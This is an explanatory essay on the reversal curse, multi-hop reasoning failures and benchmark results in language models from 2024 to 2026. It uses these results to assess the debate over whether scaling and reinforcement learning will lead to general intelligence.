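| GPT-4o mini | 10.7% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% |
| People | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

Random guessing would score 16.7%, so GPT-4o did no better than chance in 2024. GPT-4o mini did worse because it tended to pick the tempting wrong answers. Two years later, the best models scored above the human average.

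The leaderboard also suggests that training a model to reason helped more than making it larger. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 23.0%, only slightly more than Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, at 19.9%. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, scored 30.9%, compared with 18.9% for DeepSeek-V3. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model and one of the two best on the questions about Alice's relatives and friends, scored only 22.8%.

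According to Tabbit, the human figure comes from nine native English speakers with at least high school mathematics, who answered 25 questions each. The standard error for those 225 answers is about 2.5 points even if the nine were equally good, so a lead of 2.9 points is too small to show that the models are better than people in general. The results do show that the best models now do about as well as an ordinary careful reader on trick questions of this type.

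## 2024 to 2026: reversed facts in newer models

In models since GPT-4, success at reversing a fact depends on where the model gets it. Models that learn an invented fact in one order through fine-tuning still cannot reverse it. With real facts, the gap between forward and reversed questions is much smaller. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 did 9 percentage points worse on reversed questions when it answered at once, and 2 points worse when it reasoned first. Capable models can usually reverse a fact easily when it is in the prompt.

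### Why the Tom Cruise question no longer tests anything

A new model's ability to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is now weak evidence that it can reverse facts, because it may have seen the answer in training. In 2023 few texts named her before her son, Tom Cruise, but research on the reversal curse then made the question well known. Language Log reprinted it, and the technology site The Decoder ran an article titled *Language models know Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son*. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* still used the example in February 2026, with the question in both directions. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, from an online course, tells students that newer models probably answer correctly and asks them to compare the date of the research with their model's training cutoff.

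Training on pages like these gives a model many examples of Cruise's name following his mother's, so it no longer has to reverse the fact to name her son.

Re-running the rest of the celebrity experiment would still be informative, since few of its other 1,572 pairs got any publicity. But no re-run of either this experiment or the one with instructions in two orders is known for a leading model of 2025 or 2026. The evidence on newer models comes mostly from tests with different facts and scoring methods.

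### Invented facts learned by fine-tuning

Researchers have repeated the experiment with invented celebrities most often. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues ran it on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). The model might already have learned the facts, which Berglund and colleagues had published in 2023, but it scored near chance before fine-tuning.

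They gave the model a description and compared the probability of the right name with the probabilities of three wrong ones. Guessing would score 25%, but after fine-tuning on name-first facts the model scored close to zero. The training set also contained a second group of celebrities, whose facts appeared in both orders. Only this second group's names had followed a description in training, and the model always preferred them, whatever the description said. It had learned which names tend to follow descriptions, but not which name belongs to which description. The below-chance score reflects this general preference and doesn't show that training had weakened the link to the right name.

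The most recent model with a known result of this kind is Qwen-3.5, which scored 0.0% on reversed facts in Jeon and colleagues' 2026 comparison with diffusion models. No such result is known for the leading commercial models of 2026. The curse has persisted in every recent left-to-right model that researchers fine-tuned in the ordinary way on isolated facts in one order, but these were not the strongest models of their time.

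Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to reverse facts in its prompt to address the failure. They asked a language model to reword each training sentence and gave it examples of reversals. They also showed it the whole training set together with one document and asked what it could infer from combining them. Adding the resulting sentences to the fine-tuning data raised accuracy on reversed celebrity facts to nearly 100%.

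This is another way of training on both orders, which Neel Nanda had called sidestepping the problem. But here the model itself works out the reversed sentence while the original is in its context, and then learns the result, like the language learner who repeats "casa, house, casa, house". This requires extra computation during training, and someone has to decide in advance which inferences are worth generating.

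Their study also found that fine-tuning alone sometimes produces a little reversal. One dataset described the properties and relations of 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words replacing the real ones so that the model could not use what it already knew. Dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". After ordinary fine-tuning, the model did better than chance on reversed relations, such as getting from "birds include eagles" to "eagles are a type of bird". Lampinen and colleagues suggested that other sentences helped. If the model has also read that eagles have wings, it can connect eagles with birds by association, without inferring anything from the original sentence. Most real facts have related facts that could help in this way. The 2023 experiment probably shows the curse at its most severe, because an invented composer with a single symphony has none.

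*Latent learning* (2025), a later paper from the same line of work, connects these failures to a finding about rats. Blodgett in 1929, and later Tolman, described rats that explored a maze and learned things about it that were useless at the time but might help later. Next-token training does little to make a model learn what would help only with a later, reversed question. The paper proposes episodic memory, a store of particular past experiences, as a complement to learning in the weights. A system that can retrieve the original sentence into its context can use it to answer questions in either direction.

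### Real facts recalled at once

Calderon and colleagues tested what models know from their original training. They asked 13 models, the newest being GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In one passage, three former members of Friends Again form the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The forward question asks for the bassist, who appears later in the passage, and the reversed question asks for the band. Each model responded eight times to each of two wordings of every question. A model passed if more than half of its gradable responses to both wordings were correct.

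The title of their paper refers to two reasons why a model might give a wrong answer. The fact may be missing from its weights (an empty shelf), or it may be there but out of reach (a lost key). To find out whether a fact was stored, the researchers gave the model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears and had it supply the answer. They counted a fact as recalled only if the model passed on both the forward and the reversed question. The last column below divides the second by the first:

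| Model | Stored | Recalled at once | Recalled only with reasoning | Stored but not recalled | Share of stored facts recalled at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 61% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 47% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 24% |
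| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 6% |

In the Gemma models, access improved along with storage. The larger model can recall 47% of the facts it stores, compared with 6% for the smaller one (last column). Calderon and colleagues concluded that scaling increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve what it can access, citing the rise in the share of facts stored but not recalled, from 13.0% to 31.6%. But the larger model also stores five times as many facts, so there are more that it could fail to recall.

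On the facts it had stored, GPT-5 passed 82.9% of the forward questions and 74% of the reversed ones. Of the 13 models, all but Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reversed questions. The pattern held when the researchers compared answers of the same type, such as people with people, so the difficulty of producing some kinds of answer does not fully explain it.

GPT-5 passed both kinds of question for about 65% of its stored facts and the forward question for about 83%, so it could reverse roughly 78% of the facts it could recall forward. As a rough comparison, GPT-4 managed 33% in 2023 on questions about celebrities and their parents, under more lenient scoring.

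It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from better models, because the facts are so different. Pages outside Wikipedia may also state the same facts in the opposite order. The reversed questions sometimes contain extra clues. For example, many films may have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question about one of them also names its director, Paola Cortellesi. Nobody outside the companies knows in which order the models saw each fact, so the 9-point gap can't be a pure measure of the reversal curse.

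When the researchers offered four answers to choose from, models did no worse on reversed questions than on forward ones, and nine did better. Calderon and colleagues took this as evidence that models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. The result doesn't establish that, because the options supply the missing names and a model can still retrieve the fact in the forward direction. The earlier multiple-choice experiment by Lin and colleagues has the same problem.

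The study's test of storage has a similar limit. The passage always stops before the later of the two names, so a model that has stored the fact in only one direction will pass. If it then fails the reversed question, the study counts this as a lost key, though the model may never have stored the fact in that direction. The study does establish that when leading models fail these questions, it is seldom because they never learned the fact, but it leaves open whether the weights also contain the reverse.

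### How reasoning recovers a reversed fact

With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 gained 12 points on forward questions and 19 on reversed ones, which brought it to about 95% and 93%. A model can do this without any reverse entry in its weights. Take a question that Calderon and colleagues use as an example, which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If the name of the club does not bring up the answer directly, a model can get there in three steps:

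1. It proposes candidates. The Boardwalk was in Manchester, so it might list the Stone Roses, Happy Mondays and Oasis.
2. It recalls where each band first played. These are forward facts, from the band to the place.
3. It looks for the Boardwalk among the results and answers Oasis.

Let c be the probability that the right candidate gets onto the list, and f the probability that the model then recalls its forward fact and spots the match. The search succeeds with probability

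c × f.

If f is 0.95, the success rate is about 86% when c is 0.9 but only about 2% when c is 0.02. The search fails if the model does not produce the right candidate, however reliably it recalls the forward fact.

The question about the Boardwalk contains good clues, because there are a limited number of famous bands from Manchester. "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" asks for a composer, but nothing else in it points to the name Uriah Hawthorne. Nothing in Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name suggests a film star either, and GPT-4 needed a reader's help to find her son in 2023. Models trained to reason have still recovered some invented facts, perhaps because fine-tuning makes the models more likely to produce the invented names in general, so some of them turn up as guesses.

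The results for rare facts fit this account. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited fifth. Reasoning raised these figures to about 96% and 83%. Recall of obscure facts improved more but remained much lower, as one would expect if obscure names are harder to retrieve. Other explanations are possible, because these figures combine forward and reversed questions.

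Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, examined what models write when they reason about simple factual questions. The text mostly lists possible answers, recalls related facts or describes a plan for a search, and it seldom contains deductions. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that gave away the answer, put the rest of the list in the prompt and switched reasoning off. The model still answered correctly. Meaningless text of the same length did not help with this question, so the names of the earlier kings must have made the difference.

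Recalling useful facts accounts for only part of the benefit. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The extra tokens apparently allow the network to do more computation, regardless of their content. Beyond a certain length, more filler made results worse, and filler alone never matched real reasoning over repeated attempts. Gekhman and colleagues did not analyze reversed questions separately, so the three steps above are a plausible explanation of GPT-5's gain, but no one has observed them directly.

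The second step can also go wrong if the model makes up a forward fact, as one model did when it credited *Abyssal Melodies* to Xavier Pendleton. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check the facts in the reasoning. On the same set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the recalled facts were true, and 26.4% were correct when at least one was false. Part of this gap probably arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

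How well reasoning works also depends on the model. Reasoning did not narrow the gap between forward and reversed questions in the Gemma models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that even models trained to reason do not, by default, recall facts as well as they could. Telling these models to think step by step still helped them with trivia, though they no longer need that instruction for mathematics. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, made their reasoning better at recalling facts.

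### Facts in the prompt or from a search

Lampinen and colleagues also put the data on invented celebrities into Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on it, and the model answered almost all the reversed questions correctly. Prompting had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning with nonsense comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and the opposite. They suspected that unfamiliar words make it harder for the model to use a long prompt.

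Older models could fail to reverse even a single sentence in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, the text "The son of Michael is John" followed by "The father of John is", and GPT-2 still ranked a wrong name above "Michael". The smallest GPT-3 had succeeded at a similar task in 2023, but its prompt contained three worked examples. So left-to-right models don't automatically learn to reverse a statement in the prompt. The ability seems to have come with better training, larger models or both.

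There is no known published test of reversed questions with web search. Search should make them easy when a page states the fact, because a search engine can find the page by either name, regardless of their order in the sentence, and the model can then read the answer in its context. Search does not help when no page states the fact, or when the model relies on memory instead of searching.

### Combining two facts

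A related weakness appears when an answer depends on two facts that a model learned separately. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on the separate facts, and for 450 of the pairs they also included the combined question and its answer. They then asked the models the combined questions for the other 243 pairs, for example in which city Russ's spouse was born.

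The models did well when they wrote out the steps, but all four scored at chance when they had to answer at once, even though they knew the individual facts. As with reversal, the information was in the weights, and the models could use it after writing the missing name into their context.

Balesni and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the model fails only because it stores the two facts in the wrong order. A transformer processes text through a series of layers, so it can look up Hay's birthplace only after an earlier layer has identified Hay. Llama 3 8B still failed when they forced it to store the marriages in earlier layers and the birthplaces in later ones. It did answer some questions correctly when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when one fact was invented and the other was real. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favorite programming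 language was Scala, the model might be asked who created that person's favorite language. It got about 20% of such questions right, compared with about 65% when the question named the language directly.

They suspected that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce the word "Hay", while the second step needs Hay as an input. This is close to Wang and Sun's explanation of the reversal curse, in which a model represents the same entity differently as an input and as an output.

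Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found good evidence for this idea in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Shi taught them changed facts, such as a new country of citizenship for a person, then asked questions that combined the new fact with another one, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. The models could repeat the new fact at least 97% of the time but answered about 30% of the combined questions correctly. When the questions used facts the models had learned earlier, they answered 51% to 54% correctly.

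Shi then changed one internal vector, at the point in the question where the model should have worked out the country. The new vector was the one the original model computes when it reads the country's name in a neutral sentence. In the model Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy on one form of the questions from between 21% and 28%, depending on the method of fine-tuning, to about 54%. The second step had been working all along but had received the wrong input. Shi turned this into a training method by adding a term to the loss,

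‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²,

where h is the model's vector after a phrase like "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" and e is the original model's vector after reading "Japan". The term is zero when the two are equal. Models trained this way answered 62% to 71% of the combined questions, without any such questions in their training data.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a similar explanation. The lower layers of its models identify the intermediate entity, but the upper layers have mainly learned to turn it into an answer rather than reason further with it. Training a model to reuse the same circuitry for the second step substantially improved its results.

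Larger models have become much better at this with real facts, even without such remedies. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so radon). The models had to answer without any written reasoning:

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
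| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Greenblatt chose unusual combinations so that the models were unlikely to have memorized the answers. For Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the prompts also contained the numbers from 1 to 300. This filler helped here too, and without it the two models answered 17% and 46% of the two-fact questions correctly. Google does not let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. He thought there was a small chance that hidden reasoning had inflated the scores. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.

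In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without writing out the steps. He proposed testing this by asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts. His harder question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead (76 + 6 = 82). Gemini 3 Pro found it 80% of the time with filler in the prompt, and Claude Opus 4.5 never did.

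## 2025 and 2026: what the failures imply about general intelligence

By 2026, leading models could reverse most of the real facts they had stored and combine facts that GPT-4 could not. Whether the earlier failures still count against scaling depends on how well the critics' argument holds up once all its steps are on the page:

1. General intelligence requires systematic generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to every case with the same structure.
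2. Failures such as the reversal curse and the Alice problem show that language models lack this ability.
3. More scale will not supply it.
4. Therefore, scaling will not produce general intelligence.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "systematic generalization" means the same thing in each of them.

### How systematic a general intelligence has to be

People struggle to recite the alphabet backward, and many don't notice the mistake when a question puts Moses on the ark instead of Noah. General intelligence can therefore require only about as much consistency as people have. How much it requires also depends on how general intelligence is defined. Mollick (2026) defines it in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. Patel (2025) defines it in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* as one that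 could completely automate 95% of knowledge work jobs. A system might meet either definition without generalizing as people do, if its developers had trained it on nearly every kind of task it would face.

Patel argues that developers can't train models separately for every task a job requires. He describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed what makes human workers valuable. They do many small tasks that need judgment, and the tasks differ between workplaces and from one day to the next. Building a separate training program for the way one laboratory prepares its slides would not be worth the money, while a new employee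 learns it from a few comments.

This is a good reason to think that general intelligence requires some kind of generalization. But the ability at issue is a broad one, learning new tasks from little instruction, while the experiments on reversed facts and Alice's family tested something much narrower. A system could learn to recognize macrophages from a page of notes in its prompt and still be unable to reverse a fact stored in its weights. The critics' argument works only if failing the narrow tests is a sign that a system lacks the broad ability.

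### Missing, unreliable or out of reach

A wrong answer can mean that a model lacks an ability, that it has the ability but uses it unreliably, or that it has stored a fact and can't recall it. The failures do not all fit the same description:

| Failure | Best description | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing an invented fact learned by fine-tuning | Missing ability | GPT-3 gave the correct name no more probability than a random one |
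| The Alice problem | Ability used unreliably | GPT-4 nearly always solved one variation and nearly always failed another |
| Altered riddles | Ability used unreliably | Models that reasoned at length solved many more of them |
| Reversed questions about real facts | Fact stored but not recalled | GPT-5 went from 74% to about 93% on stored facts when it reasoned first |

Even in the first row, the failure is more a limit of the training process than of the trained model. GPT-3 could reverse a statement in its prompt, but ordinary fine-tuning on a statement did not store the reversed fact in its weights.

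The Alice problem is harder to classify. The models could count the girls in the family, which takes the same addition, and the best of them sometimes gave a complete and correct explanation. If systematicity is about what a mind can do, as it was for Fodor and Pylyshyn, those successes count in the models' favor. A critic can reply that someone who understands why the answer is M + 1 does not lose that understanding when M changes from 1 to 4. The models of 2024 seem to have had the right method available but not to have applied it consistently. More reasoning or a second check can often correct that defect, whereas neither helps when an ability is absent.

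The last row is the least certain, because GPT-5 may have found the answer by listing candidates without having stored the reversed fact. How it found the answer hardly matters to a user who gets the right one, but it matters for predicting which questions will still fail.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that ordinary training does not store the obvious consequences of a new fact and that models have often been inconsistent in applying methods they have learned. It does not support the stronger claim that language models lack systematic generalization. These are serious shortcomings, but they do not by themselves prove the critics' argument, because they may shrink as models improve.

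### How the failures respond to size

The reversal curse and the Alice problem responded to size in different ways, and two later tests add to the contrast:

| Test | Models compared | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed invented facts | GPT-3, 350 million to 175 billion parameters | None |
| Alice problem | Llama 3.1, 8 to 405 billion; Qwen 2.5, 1.5 to 72 billion | More correct answers |
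| Stored Wikipedia facts recalled at once, in both directions | Gemma 3, 1 to 27 billion | From 6% to 47% |
| Altered riddles, without extended reasoning | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | From 57.4% down to 34.6% |

Differences in what training rewards would explain all four rows. In the GPT-3 experiment, nothing in the fine-tuning texts rewarded producing the name after the description, so a larger network learned only the forward fact. Ordinary text contains many examples of arithmetic and family relations, and it states some Wikipedia facts in both orders, so a larger network has examples to learn from. Training on ordinary text also rewards a model for remembering the answer to a famous riddle, and the larger model seems to have learned that answer so strongly that it gave it where it didn't fit.

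If this is right, making models larger will not remove a failure that training never penalizes. The flat line for GPT-3 is good evidence of that. But scaling also adds data, including more facts in both orders, so it can make reversal failures rare in practice without removing their cause. Scaling also improved the Alice results without any change of method. The premise that scale will not help is therefore true of the reversal curse in its strict form, but false in general.

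The same explanation limits the scaling argument. Before assuming that a larger model will acquire an ability, even a simple one, a company has to ask whether anything in the training makes that ability useful for predicting text or earning a reward.

### Whether reinforcement learning counts as scaling

Most of the gains on the Alice problem and on trick questions came after developers added reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 did far better than DeepSeek-V3, the model it came from, though its network is no larger. Both sides of the scaling debate have cited such gains as support for their view.

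Soon after R1's release, Marcus argued in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that reasoning models such as R1 confirmed his 2022 essay. He reasoned that developers would not have needed a new technique if adding data and computation had been enough. He also counted R1 as partly neurosymbolic because DeepSeek trained it with a "rule-based reward system", in which fixed rules check some kinds of answers.

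Marcus's first point is right. The scaling argument of 2020 predicted progress from a falling next-token loss. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes a long solution, a grader scores the result, and training adjusts every step of the solution according to that score. His point about neurosymbolic methods is much weaker. The rules grade R1 during training, but afterward R1 answers questions with a neural network alone. If an answer key is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, the term no longer distinguishes what Marcus recommended from what his opponents were doing.

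Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the research company SSI, gave two answers in an interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025. He first described reinforcement learning as a different type of scaling, then said he "wouldn't even call it scaling", because he thought the real question was whether a company is using its computing power productively. He said that pre-training (the original next-token training on a large collection of text) was a low-risk investment for companies because they knew a bigger run would bring some improvement, whereas research offers no such assurance.

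Patel put the objection more sharply, accusing optimists of "laundering the prestige" of pre-training to support forecasts about reinforcement learning. Pre-training loss had fallen almost as predictably as a physical law, he argued, but nobody had published a well-fitted trend for reinforcement learning. He cited an estimate by Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's published charts, that total computation for reinforcement learning would have to grow about a millionfold to produce a gain similar to that between GPT generations. The great improvement in models over the following year does not refute this estimate, because outsiders can't tell how much of it came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, credits that model to years of research and to large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

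Search is easier to classify because it gives a model a tool for looking up facts and reading them in its context, without changing any of the quantities in the scaling laws.

The sceptics were right that making pre-trained models bigger would not be enough, at least at the sizes companies could afford. Their claim that the field needed a different kind of system has much less support, because the new methods kept the transformer and back-propagation, and companies then scaled those methods up too. Needing new methods does make forecasts less certain, because no curve predicts when someone will invent the next one.

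### What research mathematics shows

In 2026 language models achieved much more in mathematics than most people would have expected after the failures of 2023 and 2024. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) lists the main events. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September and hundreds of further solutions in October. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, produced with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean and its library have verified the proof.

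As far as outsiders know, these models still begin with the next-token training that produces the reversal curse. Their success shows that a system unable to infer "B is A" from "A is B" can still do harder things, which much of the reaction to the curse assumed was impossible. Machines can acquire abilities that people find hard before ones that people find easy.

The proofs do not show that the gap has closed. A model at work on a proof writes its definitions and intermediate results into its context, where even GPT-3 could reverse a statement. Mathematicians can also tolerate an unreliable model because a program catches its mistakes. Suppose a model finds a correct proof of some step in only 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent and a checker rejects every wrong one, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

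1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994.

Someone who asks the same model once, without a checker, gets a right answer 5% of the time. OpenAI has not published the real rates for its October results, as Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*. He wrote that the system might be a real step toward general intelligence or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data that works nowhere else, and that OpenAI had released too little to tell.

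In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant general intelligence had arrived. Alpöge had guided the work for months. The proof ran to 250,000 pages and, as far as Marcus had heard, introduced no new techniques. It also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or even thousands of people had built over several years. No comparable library exists for medicine or business. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, after which little else changed.

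The comparison with Deep Blue fits the method better than the model. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general product. Mollick had Claude Fable 5.2 write six games for a tiny keyboard that has no public instructions, draft a business plan and rebuild a literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. But a proof checker is specific to mathematics, and nobody could have checked the Auden course in the same way.

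Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, drew the opposite lesson. In remarks that Zvi quotes, he expected the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI. He and Marcus both link the success to verification, but they disagree about how much important work can be verified.

A proof has to be correct to pass the checker, even if no human can follow it. So De Toffoli and Duede's objection that proofs nobody understands bring mathematics no insight has little bearing on what the models can do, though it may give mathematicians good reason to be disappointed.

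### Ordinary work

Models look less capable in tests of everyday office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, using the standards for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October 2026, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues counted this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

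In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the employee standard.

One of the October failures resembles the Alice problem, because in both a model failed to apply something it could have worked out. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. It had enough information to see the mistake, since it had set the budget itself, and a system that can help with research mathematics can surely understand that a model needs enough tokens to answer.

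Other failures did not involve logic. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after being given many examples of Epoch's style. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on tasks where they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgment. This could mean that they generalize poorly or, more simply, that developers can train models more easily on tasks with a clear right answer. The tasks come from a single organization, and their scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

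AI agents are also improving. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, at least as well as a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent managed 2.5% at the index's release, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. That is a sixfold increase across a wide range of work, much of which no program can check, but Fable 5 still fell short of the professional standard on more than four projects out of five.

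### What would count against each view

Marcus's position is strongest where it explains this contrast between mathematics and office work. In Hoffmann's interview *'Not on the Best Path'*, he held that neural networks work well near their training data and break down far from it, as his copying networks did in 1998. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) added that reasoning models do well in mathematics and code because developers can generate huge amounts of verified data for them. Open-ended fields lack such data. He allowed that scaling may be part of the solution but expected reliable AI to need new ideas.

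This view predicts slow progress wherever nobody can check answers automatically, so the gains on the Remote Labor Index and SimpleBench count somewhat against it. On SimpleBench, which asks trick questions about everyday situations, models went from chance to about the human average. In 2014 Marcus proposed his own test, in which an AI watches a film that is not in its training data and explains why the characters act as they do and why a line is funny. He told Hoffmann that he would be "genuinely impressed" by a system that did this as reliably as an average person. Passing the test would not settle whether AI needs symbols, because he could classify the successful system as a hybrid, as he did with R1.

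Sutskever's criticism carries particular weight because he helped create the systems he criticizes. He told Patel that models generalize "dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem. He described a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by restoring the first. To explain how such a model can excel on tests, he imagined two competitive programming students. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models resemble the first student to an even greater degree.

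One reply is that evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever accepted this for vision and movement but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for. He concluded that people have a better way of learning. His inference is plausible but not certain, since mathematics may draw on older abilities that evolution shaped. He also said he had ideas about the missing principle that he could not discuss, so nobody outside his company can evaluate them.

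Sutskever doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He would be proved wrong if scale alone did so, or if a model learned new skills from as little experience as people need. There is already some evidence of efficient learning. On ARC-AGI-3, a test that places models in unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reported that it used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. This seriously weakens the claim that models can't learn efficiently in a new situation. It does not address Sutskever's point about how models acquire that ability, because Astra was trained on vastly more data than any person sees.

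Patel is concerned with what happens after such a learning episode ends. He thinks the bottleneck is learning on the job. He argues that companies are wasting money by training models in advance to use a browser or Excel if models will soon learn at work as people do, and that general intelligence is not close if they won't. He accepts that skills such as using browsers and terminals are cheaper to teach once than to every copy separately, but argues that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company.

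The reversal curse matters more to this argument than to any other, although Patel does not mention it in the essay. A model can use a worker's experience flexibly while it is in the context. If a company moves that experience into the weights by ordinary fine-tuning, the model may be able to use each fact only in the direction in which it appeared in the training data.

Patel expected companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He predicted that in 2030 AI would earn hundreds of billions in revenue but would not have automated all knowledge work. Full automation before then would contradict him, and so would a system that did most jobs using only skills from its original training. An automated AI researcher might also solve continual learning early, though he found this implausible for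 a system without a child's ability to learn. As of 2026, Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reports early evidence that it can't.

Others think the difference between weights and context matters little. Several participants in the 2023 discussion leaned this way, and later results have strengthened their case. Models can reverse facts almost perfectly when the facts are in the prompt, and reasoning lets them recover most of the real facts they fail to reverse immediately. A model can also write out the consequences of new documents and then train on what it wrote. On this view, a system that keeps good notes and searches them well doesn't need weights that let it recall facts in both directions.

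The hardest cases for this view are problems where nobody knows which facts to look up. A scientist may notice that an obscure result from years ago bears on today's experiment, without having searched for it. A model that stores the result in one direction, under a name the experiment doesn't suggest, will neither recall it nor search for it. Researchers could test this by planting invented findings in a model's original training data, each in a single order, and giving it problems that depend on the findings but don't name them. If reasoning models with search solved these problems as often as models trained on the findings in both orders, one-way storage would hardly matter. A large difference would mean that it still limits models in research, even if they do well when given the relevant facts.
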